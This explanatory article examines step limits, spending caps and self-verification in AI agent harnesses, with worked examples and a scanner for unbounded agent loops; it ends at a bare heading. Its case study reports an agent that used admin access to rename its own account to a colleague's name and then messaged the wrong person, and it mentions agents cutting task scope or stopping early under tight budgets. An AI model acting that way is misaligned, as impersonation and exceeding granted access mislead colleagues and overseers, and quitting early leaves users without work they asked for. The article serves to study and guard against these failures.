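# Step budgets and self-verification passes for AI agents: whether they stop looping and catch errors

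## The agent loop, the step budget and the second check

An AI agent is a language model working inside a program that lets it act. The model receives a task and chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. A tool carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. This cycle is called the *agent loop*. The program, called the *harness*, builds each prompt, calls the tools and counts the steps.

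An agent on a long run can repeat itself without making progress, or stop and report a wrong result as right. Builders usually guard against repetition with a *step budget*, a limit on how much work a run may do, and against wrong results with a *verification pass*, a separate stage that examines a finished result and accepts or rejects it. How much protection these give depends on whether a budget prevents looping or only limits the work wasted on it, and on how many of its own errors an agent catches when it checks its work.

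### Where the safeguards sit

Ten lines of pseudocode are enough to show the loop with its safeguards in place.

```
 1  history, steps = [task], 0
 2  while steps < STEP_LIMIT:                       # step limit
 3      action, steps = model(history), steps + 1
 4      if action == FINISH:
 5          result = verify(task, environment)      # verification pass
 6          if result == ACCEPT: return "done"
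 7      else: result = run(action)
 8      history = history + [action, result]
 9      if no_progress(history): return "stalled"   # no-progress test
10  return "budget spent"
```

The model runs only on line 3, and each call to it is one step. The builder writes the rest as ordinary code. The step limit on line 2 compares a counter with a fixed number, regardless of what the agent is doing. The no-progress test on line 9 searches the history for signs that the run has stopped advancing. The verification pass on line 5 checks the environment (the files, servers, accounts and messages the agent has been working on) against the task. If the pass rejects the result, line 8 adds the verdict to the history and the model gets another turn, which uses another step.

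The harness reaches line 5 only when the model declares that it has finished, so the verifier doesn't run if the model never declares this.

### The agent that waited for Alex Turner

In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built a simulated software firm to test agents on 175 office tasks. The firm has a code host, a file store and a chat program in which language models play the colleagues. In one released run, an agent using Amazon's Nova Pro model had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the address of a code repository, then clone the repository and start a server. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe this run from its log in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of 95 failed runs.

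The agent had an administrator's login to the chat program. Its second browser action opened the page for managing users, and seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner", so that the directory listed two people of that name. It then guessed an address for the repository and another for the company wiki, and ran two web searches. None of this worked. Next it opened a private conversation with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote: "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for Alex Turner. The run ended when its budget ran out, after 98 actions and 22 minutes, with nothing cloned and the account still under its false name. (Xu and colleagues mention the episode briefly as a case of an agent "deceiving oneself", and describe the agent as renaming another user.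 The log shows that it renamed itself.)

The harness partly explains the 81 turns. Xu and colleagues ran the agent on OpenHands, an open-source framework whose documentation describes how its former evaluation harness handled each action. The harness executed commands and returned their output. When the agent sent a message, a function standing in for the user sent back a prepared reply, so that the run would not hang while the agent waited for a human. This continued until the agent finished or reached the maximum number of iterations. An agent that announces it is waiting therefore gets an immediate reply from the harness and has to take another turn. This agent only repeated its announcement in those turns, so it never went back to the chat page, where a reply from anybody would have appeared.

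A limit of 40 steps, about double Nova Pro's average of 19.6 per task across the benchmark, would have cut 58 of the run's 98 actions, all of them waiting turns. It would probably have saved an even larger share of the money, because each prompt includes the earlier history and later calls therefore tend to cost more. But it would not have prevented the run's two changes to the outside world, renaming the account and messaging the wrong person, because both happened within the first 17 actions, before the waiting began. To prevent the renaming, a limit would have had to end the run within about nine actions, and even the best model on the benchmark averaged 27 steps per task. Ending a run also does not undo the changes it has already made.

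A check against the environment would have found much more. The conversation header showed Mike Chen's name, and the user directory listed two Alex Turners. Wang and colleagues point out that both facts had already appeared on pages the agent opened, but no part of the system compared them with the agent's assumptions. Comparing the intended recipient with the actual one right after the message was sent would have exposed the mistake with more than 80 turns left to write to the right person. The agent might not have corrected the mistake even then, since Nova Pro completed only 1.7% of the benchmark's tasks, and nobody has rerun the task with such a check.

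The agent never declared that it had finished, so a verification pass placed at line 5 would never have run. A check could have helped here only if it ran after particular actions, such as sending a message, or when the no-progress test fired.

The check also has to cover the right things. For a similar task, which asks the agent to install a database called JanusGraph, the benchmark's evaluator tests whether the agent cloned the repository, whether it built the program and whether the server responds. If the agent in the Turner run had guessed the repository's address correctly after renaming itself, an evaluator like this would have passed the run even though the company directory still contained a false identity.

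### Looping, retrying and waiting

*Looping* means repeating actions, exactly or in varied form, without getting closer to finishing the task. A step count does not measure progress, since an 80-step run may be a task that needs 80 operations or one that needs 20, with 60 failed steps. On TheAgentCompany, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 40 steps per task and completed 11.4% of them, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 27 and completed 30.3%. When Xu and colleagues examined the longer runs, they found the agent stuck in loops or exploring aimlessly. A low step count doesn't show progress either. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged under 15 steps and completed 8.6% of tasks, and the researchers' impression was that it was better at giving up early on tasks it couldn't do.

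Useful retries and loops can look the same in a log. The difference is whether anything relevant changes between attempts. The agent may have changed its command in response to an error message, or its environment may have changed, as when a busy server becomes free. Retrying often works. Wang and colleagues cite figures from SWE-agent, an early coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its edits to a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, and still succeeded 57.2% of the time after one edit had failed. A harness that ended the run at the first repeated action would prevent those recoveries.

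A retry can also do harm when the action affects something outside the agent's workspace. A payment may have gone through even though its confirmation was lost, and retrying it would then pay twice. Wang and colleagues therefore count a retry as safe only if there is evidence that the first attempt had no effect, if repeating it changes nothing further, or if the receiving service discards duplicates. In 56–74% of episodes in LIMBO, a 2026 benchmark they cite, frontier models duplicated a write that was still in progress or had arrived twice. Such an agent may still appear to be making progress on every measure the harness uses.

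An agent that has asked a colleague a question may have nothing sensible to do until the answer comes. Twenty identical reports of "still waiting" are then accurate, but they are worthless if the answer cannot come. The reports look the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires checking what would end the wait and whether it can still happen. In the Turner run, the agent was waiting for a reply from a man who had never received the question.

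A script that is retrying usefully can look the same as one that will never succeed. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent must write a script that tries to reach a database once a second and runs a given command when the database is ready. A correct script prints the same waiting message repeatedly while the database starts up. The agent's first version misread the database's address, taking the host and port for the database's name. No database of that name existed, so a script relying on that version could have printed the same message forever. The agent found the fault by trying an address of that form before finishing the task. Reading the waiting messages would not have revealed it.

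### Four outcomes and three rates

That discovery is a small example of *self-verification*, in which the model that produced a result also checks it. A *verifier* can also be another model, a program or a person. The verifier checks a *candidate*, a complete result that could be right or wrong. Luo and colleagues place the candidate at the earliest moment when the environment contains a full solution. To find out whether it was correct, they replay the agent's commands up to that moment in a fresh copy of the environment and run the official test. Without an independent check like this, we can't tell whether an "accept" verdict reflects good work or a missed mistake.

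Comparing the verifier's verdict with the truth gives four outcomes. If the verifier accepts a candidate, the result is a *correct pass* when the candidate is right and a *false pass* when it is wrong. If the verifier rejects a candidate, the result is a *false alarm* when the candidate is right and a *detected error* when it is wrong. Some checks crash or time out and yield no verdict, and Luo and colleagues record those separately. A harness that treats a missing verdict as acceptance will let errors through.

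In an invented example, there are ten candidates for one task, which is to clone a given repository and start its server on port 8182. The verifier requests a page from that port and accepts the candidate if a normal page arrives within ten seconds.

| Candidate | State of the work | In fact | Verdict | Outcome | After further work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server answers | right | accept | correct pass | – |
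| 2 | Server answers | right | accept | correct pass | – |
| 3 | Server answers | right | accept | correct pass | – |
| 4 | Server answers, but needs 30 seconds to start | right | reject | false alarm | still right |
| 5 | Server runs on port 8080 | wrong | reject | detected error | repaired |
| 6 | Build failed, no server | wrong | reject | detected error | repaired |
| 7 | Server crashes on starting | wrong | reject | detected error | still wrong |
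| 8 | Server returns an error page | wrong | reject | detected error | still wrong |
| 9 | Server runs an outdated version of the code | wrong | accept | false pass | – |
| 10 | Server belongs to a different project | wrong | accept | false pass | – |

The *detection rate* is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier rejects. Six of the ten candidates are wrong and it rejects four of those, or 67%. *Pass reliability* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The verifier accepts five, and three are correct, so pass reliability is 60%. The *repair rate* is the share of correctly detected errors that the agent then fixes, here two out of four, or 50%. The agent starts with four correct results and ends with six. Both false passes happened because the verifier checked that a page came back but not whose page it was.

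The detection rate and pass reliability are easy to confuse, and they can move independently. Write *w* for the share of candidates that are wrong, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the share of right candidates that set off a false alarm. Then

pass reliability = (1 − *w*)(1 − *f*) / [(1 − *w*)(1 − *f*) + *w*(1 − *d*)].

In the table, *w* is 0.6, *d* is two thirds and *f* is one quarter. If the same verifier checks 120 candidates from a much better agent, one that gets only a tenth of them wrong, it accepts 81 of the 108 right candidates and 4 of the 12 wrong ones. Pass reliability rises from 60% to 95%, although the verifier is no better at finding errors. A verifier that accepted everything would have a pass reliability of 90% with this agent and detect no errors. High pass reliability can therefore come from a good verifier or just a good agent, and the detection rate is needed to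 determine which.

The share of all candidates that are wrong but accepted anyway, *w*(1 − *d*), may be the most important figure for whoever receives the work. Wang and colleagues call this false acceptance. It is 20% in the table and about 3% with the better agent.

Each rejection also uses up steps, because it sends the agent back into the loop. In the table, one rejection in five was a false alarm, and the work that followed it was wasted. If that false alarm had come on the last step of the budget, the pseudocode above would have returned "budget spent" even though the server was already working.

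## Choosing what to count and making the limit cover the whole run

The ten-line loop in the previous section counts only calls to the model. A builder can also count tool calls, tokens, money, clock time or levels of delegation. Each of these leaves some kind of work unlimited, and even a well-chosen count fails if part of the run happens outside the code that counts.

### What each unit misses

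| Unit | What it limits | What can still grow |
|---|---|---|
| Model turns | rounds of the agent loop | tool calls per turn, prompt length, work by sub-agents |
| Tool calls | actions the agent takes | work started inside one call, and failed calls in some frameworks |
| Tokens | text going into and out of the models | waiting time, responses that arrive without a usage report |
| Money | the bill for the models | use of models without a listed price, charges from outside services |
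| Clock time | how long the run lasts | anything fast or parallel |
| Recursion depth | levels of agents starting other agents | the number of agents on each level |

Step limits usually count model turns. In the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, a turn is one round in which the model calls tools and receives their results. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of an agent that repairs failing tests. It runs the tests in the first turn, reads two files in the second, and edits one and reruns the tests in the third. It then reports in plain text, which doesn't count towards the limit because it involves no tool calls. A limit of two would stop the agent before it edited anything.

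A turn can include one tool call or many, however. In the developer forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi described a successful run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls under a limit of 50. The agent ran on LangGraph, a framework whose limit counts *super-steps*, or rounds of the scheduler. All the tools that the model requests at once run in a single super-step. According to a reply in the thread, the run took 33 to 35 super-steps. Each round of tools averaged almost four calls, but a round of forty would also have counted as one super-step.

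The same number can also mean different things in two versions of one agent. By the reply's formula, a limit of 50 allows 25 model calls in a plain agent. It allows only 16 once the builder adds one hook that runs before every model call and another that runs at the start, because the hooks use super-steps of their own. (The formula seems slightly too strict, since the reply applies the figure of 16 to nirgi's agent, which had made 17 calls.)

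Delegation widens the gap much further. Suppose an agent may take ten turns and calls a research tool five times in each turn. Each call starts a sub-agent with its own ten-turn limit. The main agent stays within its limit, but the run can make up to 10 + 10 × 5 × 10 = 510 model calls. If the sub-agents can use the same tool to start one more level, the maximum rises to 25,510.

A limit on recursion depth would allow all of this at a depth of two. The manual for Bubble, an app builder, gives an example without AI in *infinite recursion protection*. One workflow schedules 1,000 others, and all of them run despite a depth limit of 10, because they share a parent and so each has a depth of 1. LangGraph's "recursion limit" counts super-steps, not depth.

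Counting tool calls limits the agent's actions more directly, although a single call can start many others. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a tutorial on Anthropic's hosted agents, shows an agent whose first call ran a script that launched ten web searches. Some counters also skip failed calls. Pydantic defines the tool-call limit in its Pydantic AI framework as a limit on successful calls. An agent that repeats one failing call never reaches that limit, so some other limit has to end the run.

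Tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, track the cost of a run more closely than turns do, because each prompt repeats the earlier history. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, 50 turns send about 1.3 million tokens to the model and 100 turns send about 5 million. Doubling a turn limit can therefore quadruple the input.

A spending limit measures cheap and expensive models on one scale, but the harness needs a price for each model. Docker's *Budget* explains that in Docker Agent, a program for running agents, a model without a known price adds nothing to the total, and the run continues with a warning. Anthropic's hosted service will not create a session with a cap if any model in the session lacks a public price. Both caps cover only model use, so an agent could stay within either while running up charges at an outside service.

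When a tool hangs, clock time keeps rising while every other count stands still. A time limit can stop the hung call only if the harness's timer can interrupt it. Docker's time budget counts only the time agents spend working, so a session left idle overnight doesn't expire. But the program checks the total only between turns and never interrupts a call in progress, so a tool that never returns would need its own timeout.

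### Present defaults

Most frameworks offer several of these limits but enable at most one by default. The limits below are all *hard limits*, which the harness enforces whatever the model does, unlike an advisory budget, which is only stated in the model's prompt.

LangChain documents a default limit of 25 super-steps for LangGraph's JavaScript version and 15 steps for its older agent executor. LangChain's *max_iterations* warns that setting the executor's limit to "None" could lead to an infinite loop. The default in the OpenAI Agents SDK is ten turns, according to Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party reference for version 0.6.0. OpenAI's own *Running agents* explains the limit but doesn't give the default. Most frameworks signal an error at the limit, but CrewAI's *Agents* says the agent must give its best answer, so the caller may receive unfinished work that looks finished.

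| Tool | On by default | At the limit | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Agent SDK | nothing; turn and dollar limits are optional | returns a result with an error label | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.6.0 | 10 turns | raises an exception, or runs the builder's handler | OpenAI, Tessl |
| LangGraph (JavaScript) | 25 super-steps | raises an exception | LangChain |
| LangChain's older executor | 15 steps | ends the loop | LangChain |
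| CrewAI | 20 iterations, 2 retries after an error | asks the agent for its best answer | CrewAI |
| Pydantic AI | 50 model responses | raises an exception | Pydantic |
| Docker Agent budgets | nothing; money, token and time limits are optional | stops and names the limit | Docker |
| Anthropic's hosted sessions | no spending cap | pauses the session | Avilla |

A default limit can stay in force even after a builder tries to change it. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf describes setting LangGraph's limit to 100 in the code. The setting worked locally, but the deployed program still stopped at 25.

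### Spending caps and shared budgets

A spending cap can cover delegated work by adding up spending across the whole run. Avilla gave an agent a market-research task, told it to keep going until it was confident the report was complete, and capped the session, including any sub-agents, at ten cents. The session stopped at twelve cents, after 11 tool calls and before the agent had written anything. It overshot because the platform checks the total between model requests and lets the request that exceeds the cap finish. The files and conversation were kept, and when Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at $1.83. A builder has to set the cap when creating the session because it can't be added later.

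Docker applies the same principle to named budgets. Two agents that list the same budget share it, so a limit of three cents covers their combined spending. If each agent had a separate allowance, a run could multiply its spending by starting more agents. The Claude Agent SDK also counts sub-agents' spending towards its dollar limit. Once the run reaches the limit, the SDK blocks new sub-agents and stops those still working in the background.

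None of this helps when the work is spread over many runs. If twenty worker processes each enforce a limit of $100 a day from their own memory, together they can spend $2,000 a day. Pydantic's *Spend* describes a counter in a shared database that applies one limit to all of them, but Pydantic promises only that no request will start after the budget has run out. Several runs can pass the check before any of them has recorded its cost. Fifty agents could therefore overshoot by fifty requests, whereas Avilla's single agent overshot by one.

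### The limit has to cover the feedback path

A program can contain a limit and still have a loop that the limit doesn't cover. In *When Agents Do Not Stop* (July 2026), Hou, Wang and colleagues searched 6,549 Python agent projects on GitHub for such loops. They define an *infinite agentic loop* as a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective bound. A *feedback path* is any route by which the result of one action leads to another round of the same actions. It may be an ordinary loop, a retry after an error, a cycle in a workflow, or two agents that pass a task back and forth. An action is state-growing if it adds to something that the next round reuses, such as the conversation history. Despite its name, an infinite agentic loop may well end, because the model may give an answer that lets the program leave it, but nothing guarantees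 this.

The researchers' scanner, IAL-Scan, reads a project's source code without running it. It translates the code and the framework's settings into a common description of loops, model calls, state updates and limits. It then builds a graph from this description and looks for cycles, which are groups of operations in which execution can return to where it started. For each cycle, it identifies what decides whether the cycle repeats, which may be a fixed counter, the model's output, a tool's result, an outside condition or an exception. Finally, it checks whether a limit applies to that decision or to a part of the program that encloses the whole path.

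An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a bound in this test, and neither does a limit that covers only part of the run. If an outer loop keeps calling an agent until an evaluator accepts the output, limiting the agent to five turns leaves the outer loop unbounded, because each call allows another five turns.

Hou and colleagues' main example comes from Bisheng, an open-source platform. The code sits inside a function that the rest of the program treats as a single call to the model. In simplified form it looks like this:

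```
 1  reason = None
 2  while reason is None or reason == "tool_calls":
 3      reply = call_model(messages)
 4      reason = reply.finish_reason
 5      for call in reply.tool_calls:
 6          if call.name == "$web_search":
 7              messages += [reply, search_message(call)]
 8          else:
 9              break
10  return reply
```

Line 3 calls the model, and line 4 records why the model stopped writing. If it stopped to request a web search, line 7 adds the request and a tool message to the history. The condition on line 2 still holds, so the loop calls the model again with a longer prompt. This continues as long as the model keeps requesting searches.

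The `break` on line 9 exits only the inner loop, which begins on line 5. Execution then returns to line 2, where `reason` is still "tool_calls", and the program calls the model again. The author may have intended the `break` to pass requests for other tools back to the rest of the program. If the model's first request is for another tool, the history hasn't changed, so the model receives the same prompt and may well make the same request.

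The function needs its own counter in the condition on line 2, or a deadline that can interrupt it. A turn limit on the surrounding agent wouldn't help, because the harness checks that limit between turns and this turn doesn't end until the function returns.

The scanner found 340 candidate loops in 264 of the 6,549 projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then filtered out those it classified as harmless, which left 74 reports. Two of the researchers independently read the code behind each report, and the team confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. In the other six cases, a limit covered the loop, but the scanner had not linked it to the loop, for instance because the counter was outside the loop's body.

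Retries without a limit accounted for 17 of the failures, tool-call loops for 16, and conversations between agents for 14. In the LiteRAG project, a planner keeps asking the model for a plan until the program can parse one, discarding each parsing error. An assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty reply by adding a request for "a real output" to the history and calling the model again.

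LangGraph projects accounted for 23 of the 68 failures, which is surprising because the framework has a default limit and the scanner accepts framework defaults as bounds. One possible explanation is that a loop inside a single node counts as one super-step, however many times it calls the model. The published totals don't show how many of the 23 failures involve such loops.

The study leaves out loops that make no progress but have a formal limit. The agent that spent 81 turns waiting for Alex Turner would not appear in its results, because its run had a maximum number of iterations. Finding that kind of loop requires watching the run.

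The precision figure also doesn't measure how many failures the scanner missed. To look for misses, Hou and colleagues gave the same 264 projects to a coding agent and, separately, had a model read their files one by one. These methods flagged 239 additional places, of which seven were real failures. But the researchers had picked those 264 projects because the scanner had already found a candidate in each, and they didn't recheck the other 6,285. The file-by-file method also opened only 12,958 of 34,634 files, and the coding agent hit a time or error limit in 75 projects. The scanner therefore missed at least seven failures, and 47 projects in 6,549 isn't an estimate of how common the problem is. The researchers confirmed the failures by reading code, so the study doesn't show how often these loops run away in use.

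### Auditing one's own limits

The coverage test also works by hand, on a single agent.

1. List every route that leads back to a model or tool call, including loops inside tools and inside functions that wrap the model. Write down what decides whether each one continues. Where only the model, a tool result or an error decides, add a counter or a deadline at that point.

2. Multiply the retries. Pydantic AI's limit of 50 doesn't count attempts that the provider's software or the network layer repeats. Workflow engines add retries of their own, as in Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, where an example allows three attempts per node. If the network layer tries each request three times and the engine runs the whole agent three times, 50 counted requests can become 450. JetBrains' *What Is an AI Agent Loop?* recommends separate retry budgets for tool calls, model calls and restarts of the whole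 workflow.

3. Look for code that catches every exception and tries again. Several frameworks announce a spent budget by raising an exception, so such code can catch the announcement and start the agent afresh with a full budget.

4. Follow each hand-off and find out which counter applies afterwards. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a hand-off to another agent stays within the same loop and the same turn limit. Docker's budgets don't cover agents that run in an external harness.

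5. Find every event that sets a counter back to zero. A Pydantic AI run that receives only the earlier messages starts from zero, while one that also receives the earlier usage continues the count. Restarting Docker's server clears its counters even if the conversation resumes. In the Claude Agent SDK, a user message still waiting when the agent reaches its turn limit starts a new count. Keep the total somewhere that survives a restart, and don't let the agent restart itself or raise its own limit.

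6. Test the limits where the agent will actually run. Replace the model with a stub that always asks for another tool call, set one limit low, and check that this limit ends the run. Repeat the test for each limit, then with a tool that always fails, with a tool that never returns, and with a restart halfway through.

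## Setting the size of the budget and deciding how a run ends

Once a limit covers the whole run, the builder has to choose its size. A low limit ends some runs that were about to succeed, and a high one wastes money on runs that will never succeed. The lengths of past runs show how much each increase in the limit costs and how many successes it adds.

### Working out a limit from past runs

In an invented log of 100 runs, 35 succeed by step 20, after 12 steps on average. Another 21 succeed by step 40 (30 steps on average), 11 more by step 80 (58 steps) and 3 more by step 160 (115 steps). The other 30 never succeed and continue until the harness stops them.

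With a limit of 40 steps, the two fastest groups use 1,050 steps (35 × 12 + 21 × 30) and the 44 unfinished runs use 1,760 (44 × 40), for a total of 2,810 steps and 56 successes. With a limit of 80, the fastest groups still use 1,050 steps, the 11 slower successes use 638, and the remaining 33 runs use 2,640 (33 × 80), for a total of 4,328 steps and 67 successes. Raising the limit from 40 to 80 therefore adds 1,518 steps and 11 successes, or 138 steps per additional success.

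| Limit | Successes | Steps used by all 100 runs | Steps per extra success | Unfinished runs that succeed in this stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 1,720 | 49 | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| 40 | 56 | 2,810 | 52 | 21 of 65 (32%) |
| 80 | 67 | 4,328 | 138 | 11 of 44 (25%) |
| 160 | 70 | 6,833 | 835 | 3 of 33 (9%) |

Failing runs use most of the steps between 80 and 160. The three runs that succeed in that range use 105 steps in total, and the 30 that fail use 2,400. If a no-progress test ended half of those 30 runs by step 80, each extra success would take 435 steps on average instead of 835. A builder with a good no-progress test can therefore justify a higher limit.

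Whether 138 steps is too many depends on the alternative. If having a person finish a failed task costs as much as 300 agent steps, a limit of 80 is worthwhile but a limit of 160 isn't. Another option is to restart the unfinished runs with a new limit of 40. Each restart uses at most 40 steps, so if 29% of them succeed, restarting takes no more steps per finished task than extending the runs to 80. The 56% success rate of first attempts is a poor estimate of how often restarts succeed, because the runs still unfinished at step 40 are probably on the harder tasks.

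Counting steps also understates how much a high limit uses, because later steps take more tokens. If each step again adds 1,000 tokens to the prompt, an extra success takes about 8 million input tokens between steps 40 and 80, and about 100 million between steps 80 and 160. That is about twelve times as many tokens for six times as many steps, before any discount for cached text.

The figure of 835 steps per extra success is based on only three successful runs. Another hundred runs could easily contain one such success or eight, which would change the figure to about 2,600 or 285. Even 285 is twice the figure for the previous increase in the budget, so the decision to stop at 80 looks fairly safe here, though it wouldn't be with a log of only twenty runs.

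### What the log has to contain

The builder should first run a sample of tasks with a generous limit, because the calculation needs runs that had room to continue. If the old harness stopped every run at step 40, the log shows 56 successes and 44 interrupted runs, but not how many more runs would have succeeded with a higher limit. The builder should use an independent test to decide which runs succeeded, rather than rely on the agent's own report. Each kind of task also needs a separate log, because a limit that suits a mixture of short lookups and long repairs is likely to be too high for the lookups and too low for the repairs.

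A log of past runs becomes an unreliable guide to the budget when the harness changes, even if the model stays the same. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, eight times on each of 103 research questions. In a plain harness it averaged 45.3 model calls per run and answered 19.4% of the questions correctly. In a harness with extra tools for keeping notes and clearing the history, it averaged 21.8 calls and answered 20.4% correctly. A limit of 40 calls would be shorter than the average run in the plain harness but almost twice the average run in the other. Training the model to use the extra tools reduced the average to 15.2 calls and raised the share of correct answers to 42.8%.

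### An experiment with limits and warnings

In *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested several limits on an agent that answers questions about long videos. The agent calls tools that extract frames, transcribe speech or read on-screen text, rather than loading the whole video, and answers when it judges the evidence sufficient. The harness counts the model's step, the tool-call message and the tool's execution separately, so one round usually counts as three, and the standard limit of 125 allows about 42 tool calls.

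The harness inserts a warning when a run has used 65%, 80% and 90% of its budget. Each warning gives the number of calls left and instructs the agent to stop redundant checking, settle conflicting evidence by majority vote and commit to an answer. The warnings start at 65% because most runs finish before then, and those that don't are nearly always struggling. When too little budget remains for another round of tools, the harness switches off all tools, and the model has to answer in text from the evidence it already has.

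The test used 217 questions from five benchmarks. An agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had used up its budget on each question without answering. A second agent, running on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, then attempted every question once in each condition. The test compared four limits with the warnings on.

| Limit | Tool calls (approx.) | Correct answers | Accuracy (95% interval) | Mean tokens |
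|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 91 | 41.9% (35.5–48.4) | 37,500 |
| 100 | 33 | 93 | 42.9% (36.4–49.3) | 37,800 |
| 125 | 42 | 95 | 43.8% (37.3–50.2) | 42,000 |
| 150 | 50 | 93 | 42.9% (36.4–49.3) | 44,700 |

Every run produced an answer at every limit. The best and worst limits differed by four correct answers out of 217 questions, which is well within what chance could produce in single runs. Doubling the limit from 75 to 150 raised token use by 19% and added two correct answers. Yang and colleagues adopted 125 as their default, but the results support 75 or 100 about as well, and both use fewer tokens.

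This flat curve doesn't show that larger budgets are useless in general, because the researchers chose questions on which another agent had got stuck, which left out most of the tasks where extra steps might help. The first warning also came later when the limit was higher, after about 16 tool calls at a limit of 75 and about 33 at a limit of 150. The rows of the table therefore differ both in the limit and in when the harness prompted the agent to finish.

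The researchers also compared runs with and without warnings at the limit of 125. Without warnings, 32 of the 217 runs (14.7%) produced no answer, 29 because the budget ran out and three because a tool failed beyond recovery. With warnings, every run produced an answer. Accuracy rose from 35.0% to 43.8%, a gain of 8.8 points (95% interval 2.3 to 15.2), and mean token use fell by 12%.

### Whether the warnings produced the gain

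Yang and colleagues say the forced final answer guarantees that every run produces an answer, and they credit it with the perfect completion rate at all four limits. It should therefore have prevented the 29 empty runs even without the warnings, but those runs reached the limit and returned nothing. Switching off the warnings may also have switched off the forced answer, since the same piece of software implements both, or the forced answer may have been on and failed. The paper doesn't explain which happened, and in either case we can't tell from the comparison how much the warnings contributed.

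Testing the forced answer without warnings would separate their effects. If accuracy still reached about 44%, the warnings would be adding little to it, though they might save tokens by ending runs sooner. If many runs gave wrong answers, that would suggest the agent needs advance notice to gather its evidence.

Guessing could also explain part of the gain. The questions are multiple choice and a missing answer counts as wrong, so a guess can only help. The agent's instructions also tell it to eliminate wrong options and "pick the best remaining guess" when it has no clear evidence. Some of the benchmarks offer four options per question and one offers eight. Blind guesses on the 32 unanswered questions would therefore account for about four to eight of the 19 correct answers that the warnings condition gained. If the agent had already narrowed each question to two options, guessing would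 account for about 16.

Some of the gain probably came from the remaining 185 questions, either through chance differences between single runs or because warnings helped on some questions the agent would have finished anyway. Without warnings, the agent got 76 of the 185 right, or 41.1%. If it got the same number right with warnings, it must also have answered 19 of the 32 difficult questions correctly, or 59%. It would be odd for the agent to do so much better on the questions it had failed without warnings. At the 41.1% rate, the 32 questions would account for about 13 correct answers, or six of the 8.8 points.

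How much the extra answers are worth to a builder depends on how much harm a wrong one does. The warnings condition had 19 more correct answers and 13 more wrong ones. If an empty result does no harm, the warnings are worthwhile as long as a wrong answer does less than about one and a half times as much harm as a correct one does good. That may well hold for video questions, but it may not for an agent that guesses which of two accounts to delete. Repeating the test with a "not enough evidence" option and a penalty for wrong answers would show whether warnings still help when guessing is risky.

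### Advisory budgets with a running countdown

The three warnings are occasional messages about a hard limit. An advisory budget can instead give the model a running count of what remains. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes such a feature, available in a test version on recent Claude models including Fable 5.2. The developer sets a budget of at least 20,000 tokens. Anthropic's servers then insert a marker into the conversation showing how many tokens remain, and update it as the model works. The model can use this count to decide whether to start another investigation or write up its findings.

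The countdown includes the model's reasoning, its tool calls, their results and its text, but counts each item only once. In Anthropic's example, an agent has 100,000 tokens to check some code for security problems. Its first request uses 5,000 tokens. The second adds a tool result of 2,800 and 4,000 of new reasoning and tool calls, and the third adds another result of 1,200 and a report of 6,000. The countdown ends at 81,000, even though the program resends the earlier messages with each request. This kind of advisory budget measures new work, so it can differ considerably from the bill.

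The model isn't forced to stop when the budget reaches zero, and it may exceed the budget when interrupting an action would do more damage than completing it. For a firm ceiling, Anthropic recommends also setting its maximum output parameter, which cuts off the response at the limit. But that parameter applies to each request separately, so with a ceiling of 128,000 tokens, a run of 50 requests could still generate 6.4 million. A builder who wants a firm limit on the whole run also has to count tokens in the harness or use an enforced spending cap.

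| | Hard limit | Advisory budget |
|---|---|---|
| What acts on it | the harness | the model |
| Can the run exceed it? | only by work already in progress | yes |
| Typical fault | stops in the middle of something | the agent wraps up too soon |
| How the fault appears in the log | "limit reached" | often as a normal finish |

An advisory budget and a hard limit work well together if the advisory budget is somewhat smaller. The agent then has a chance to finish in an orderly way, and the hard limit stops the runs in which it doesn't.

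### Wrapping up too early

A countdown can make an agent stop while it still has useful work to do. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warned that a model with a clearly insufficient budget, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding task that takes several hours, may decline the task, cut its scope sharply or stop with a partial result. It advised responding to unexpected refusals or early stops by raising the budget before adjusting anything else.

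The same page described a counting mistake that can have this effect even when the budget is large enough. A developer can tell the server how many tokens remain, which is necessary if the program has replaced old messages with a summary. But the server already counts the messages it receives, so if the program sends the full history and also subtracts its tokens from the remainder, those tokens count twice. In the security example, the third request would begin with a countdown of about 76,400 tokens instead of 88,200. The error grows during the run, and the countdown would be near zero after the agent had used half its budget.

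A follow-up message telling the agent to continue starts a new budget, but the countdown currently includes any earlier history still in the conversation. An agent that stopped because its budget ran out may therefore have little of the new budget left, and could stop again almost at once.

Anthropic suggests measuring token use without a budget and starting at the 99th percentile, the amount that 99% of the tasks stay within. The measurement should exclude failed runs where possible. In the invented log of 100 runs, 30 failures used all 160 steps, so the 99th percentile is 160, the same as the old limit. Of the 70 successful runs, 67 finished within 80 steps. A budget near the top of the successful runs' range would leave the agent room on hard tasks without being inflated by the failures.

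Early stops are hard to find in a log because they look like ordinary completions. The builder can run the same tasks with and without the countdown and compare how many pass an independent test. If token use and the success rate both fall with the countdown, the agent is probably leaving work unfinished.

The wording of a warning also matters. The video agent's warnings tell it to stop redundant verification and go with the majority of its observations. That may be reasonable for a multiple-choice question, but it could lead an agent that is about to release a program or send a payment to skip the check it most needs. A safer message would tell the agent to start no new work and keep enough budget to check what it has.

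### What to return at the limit

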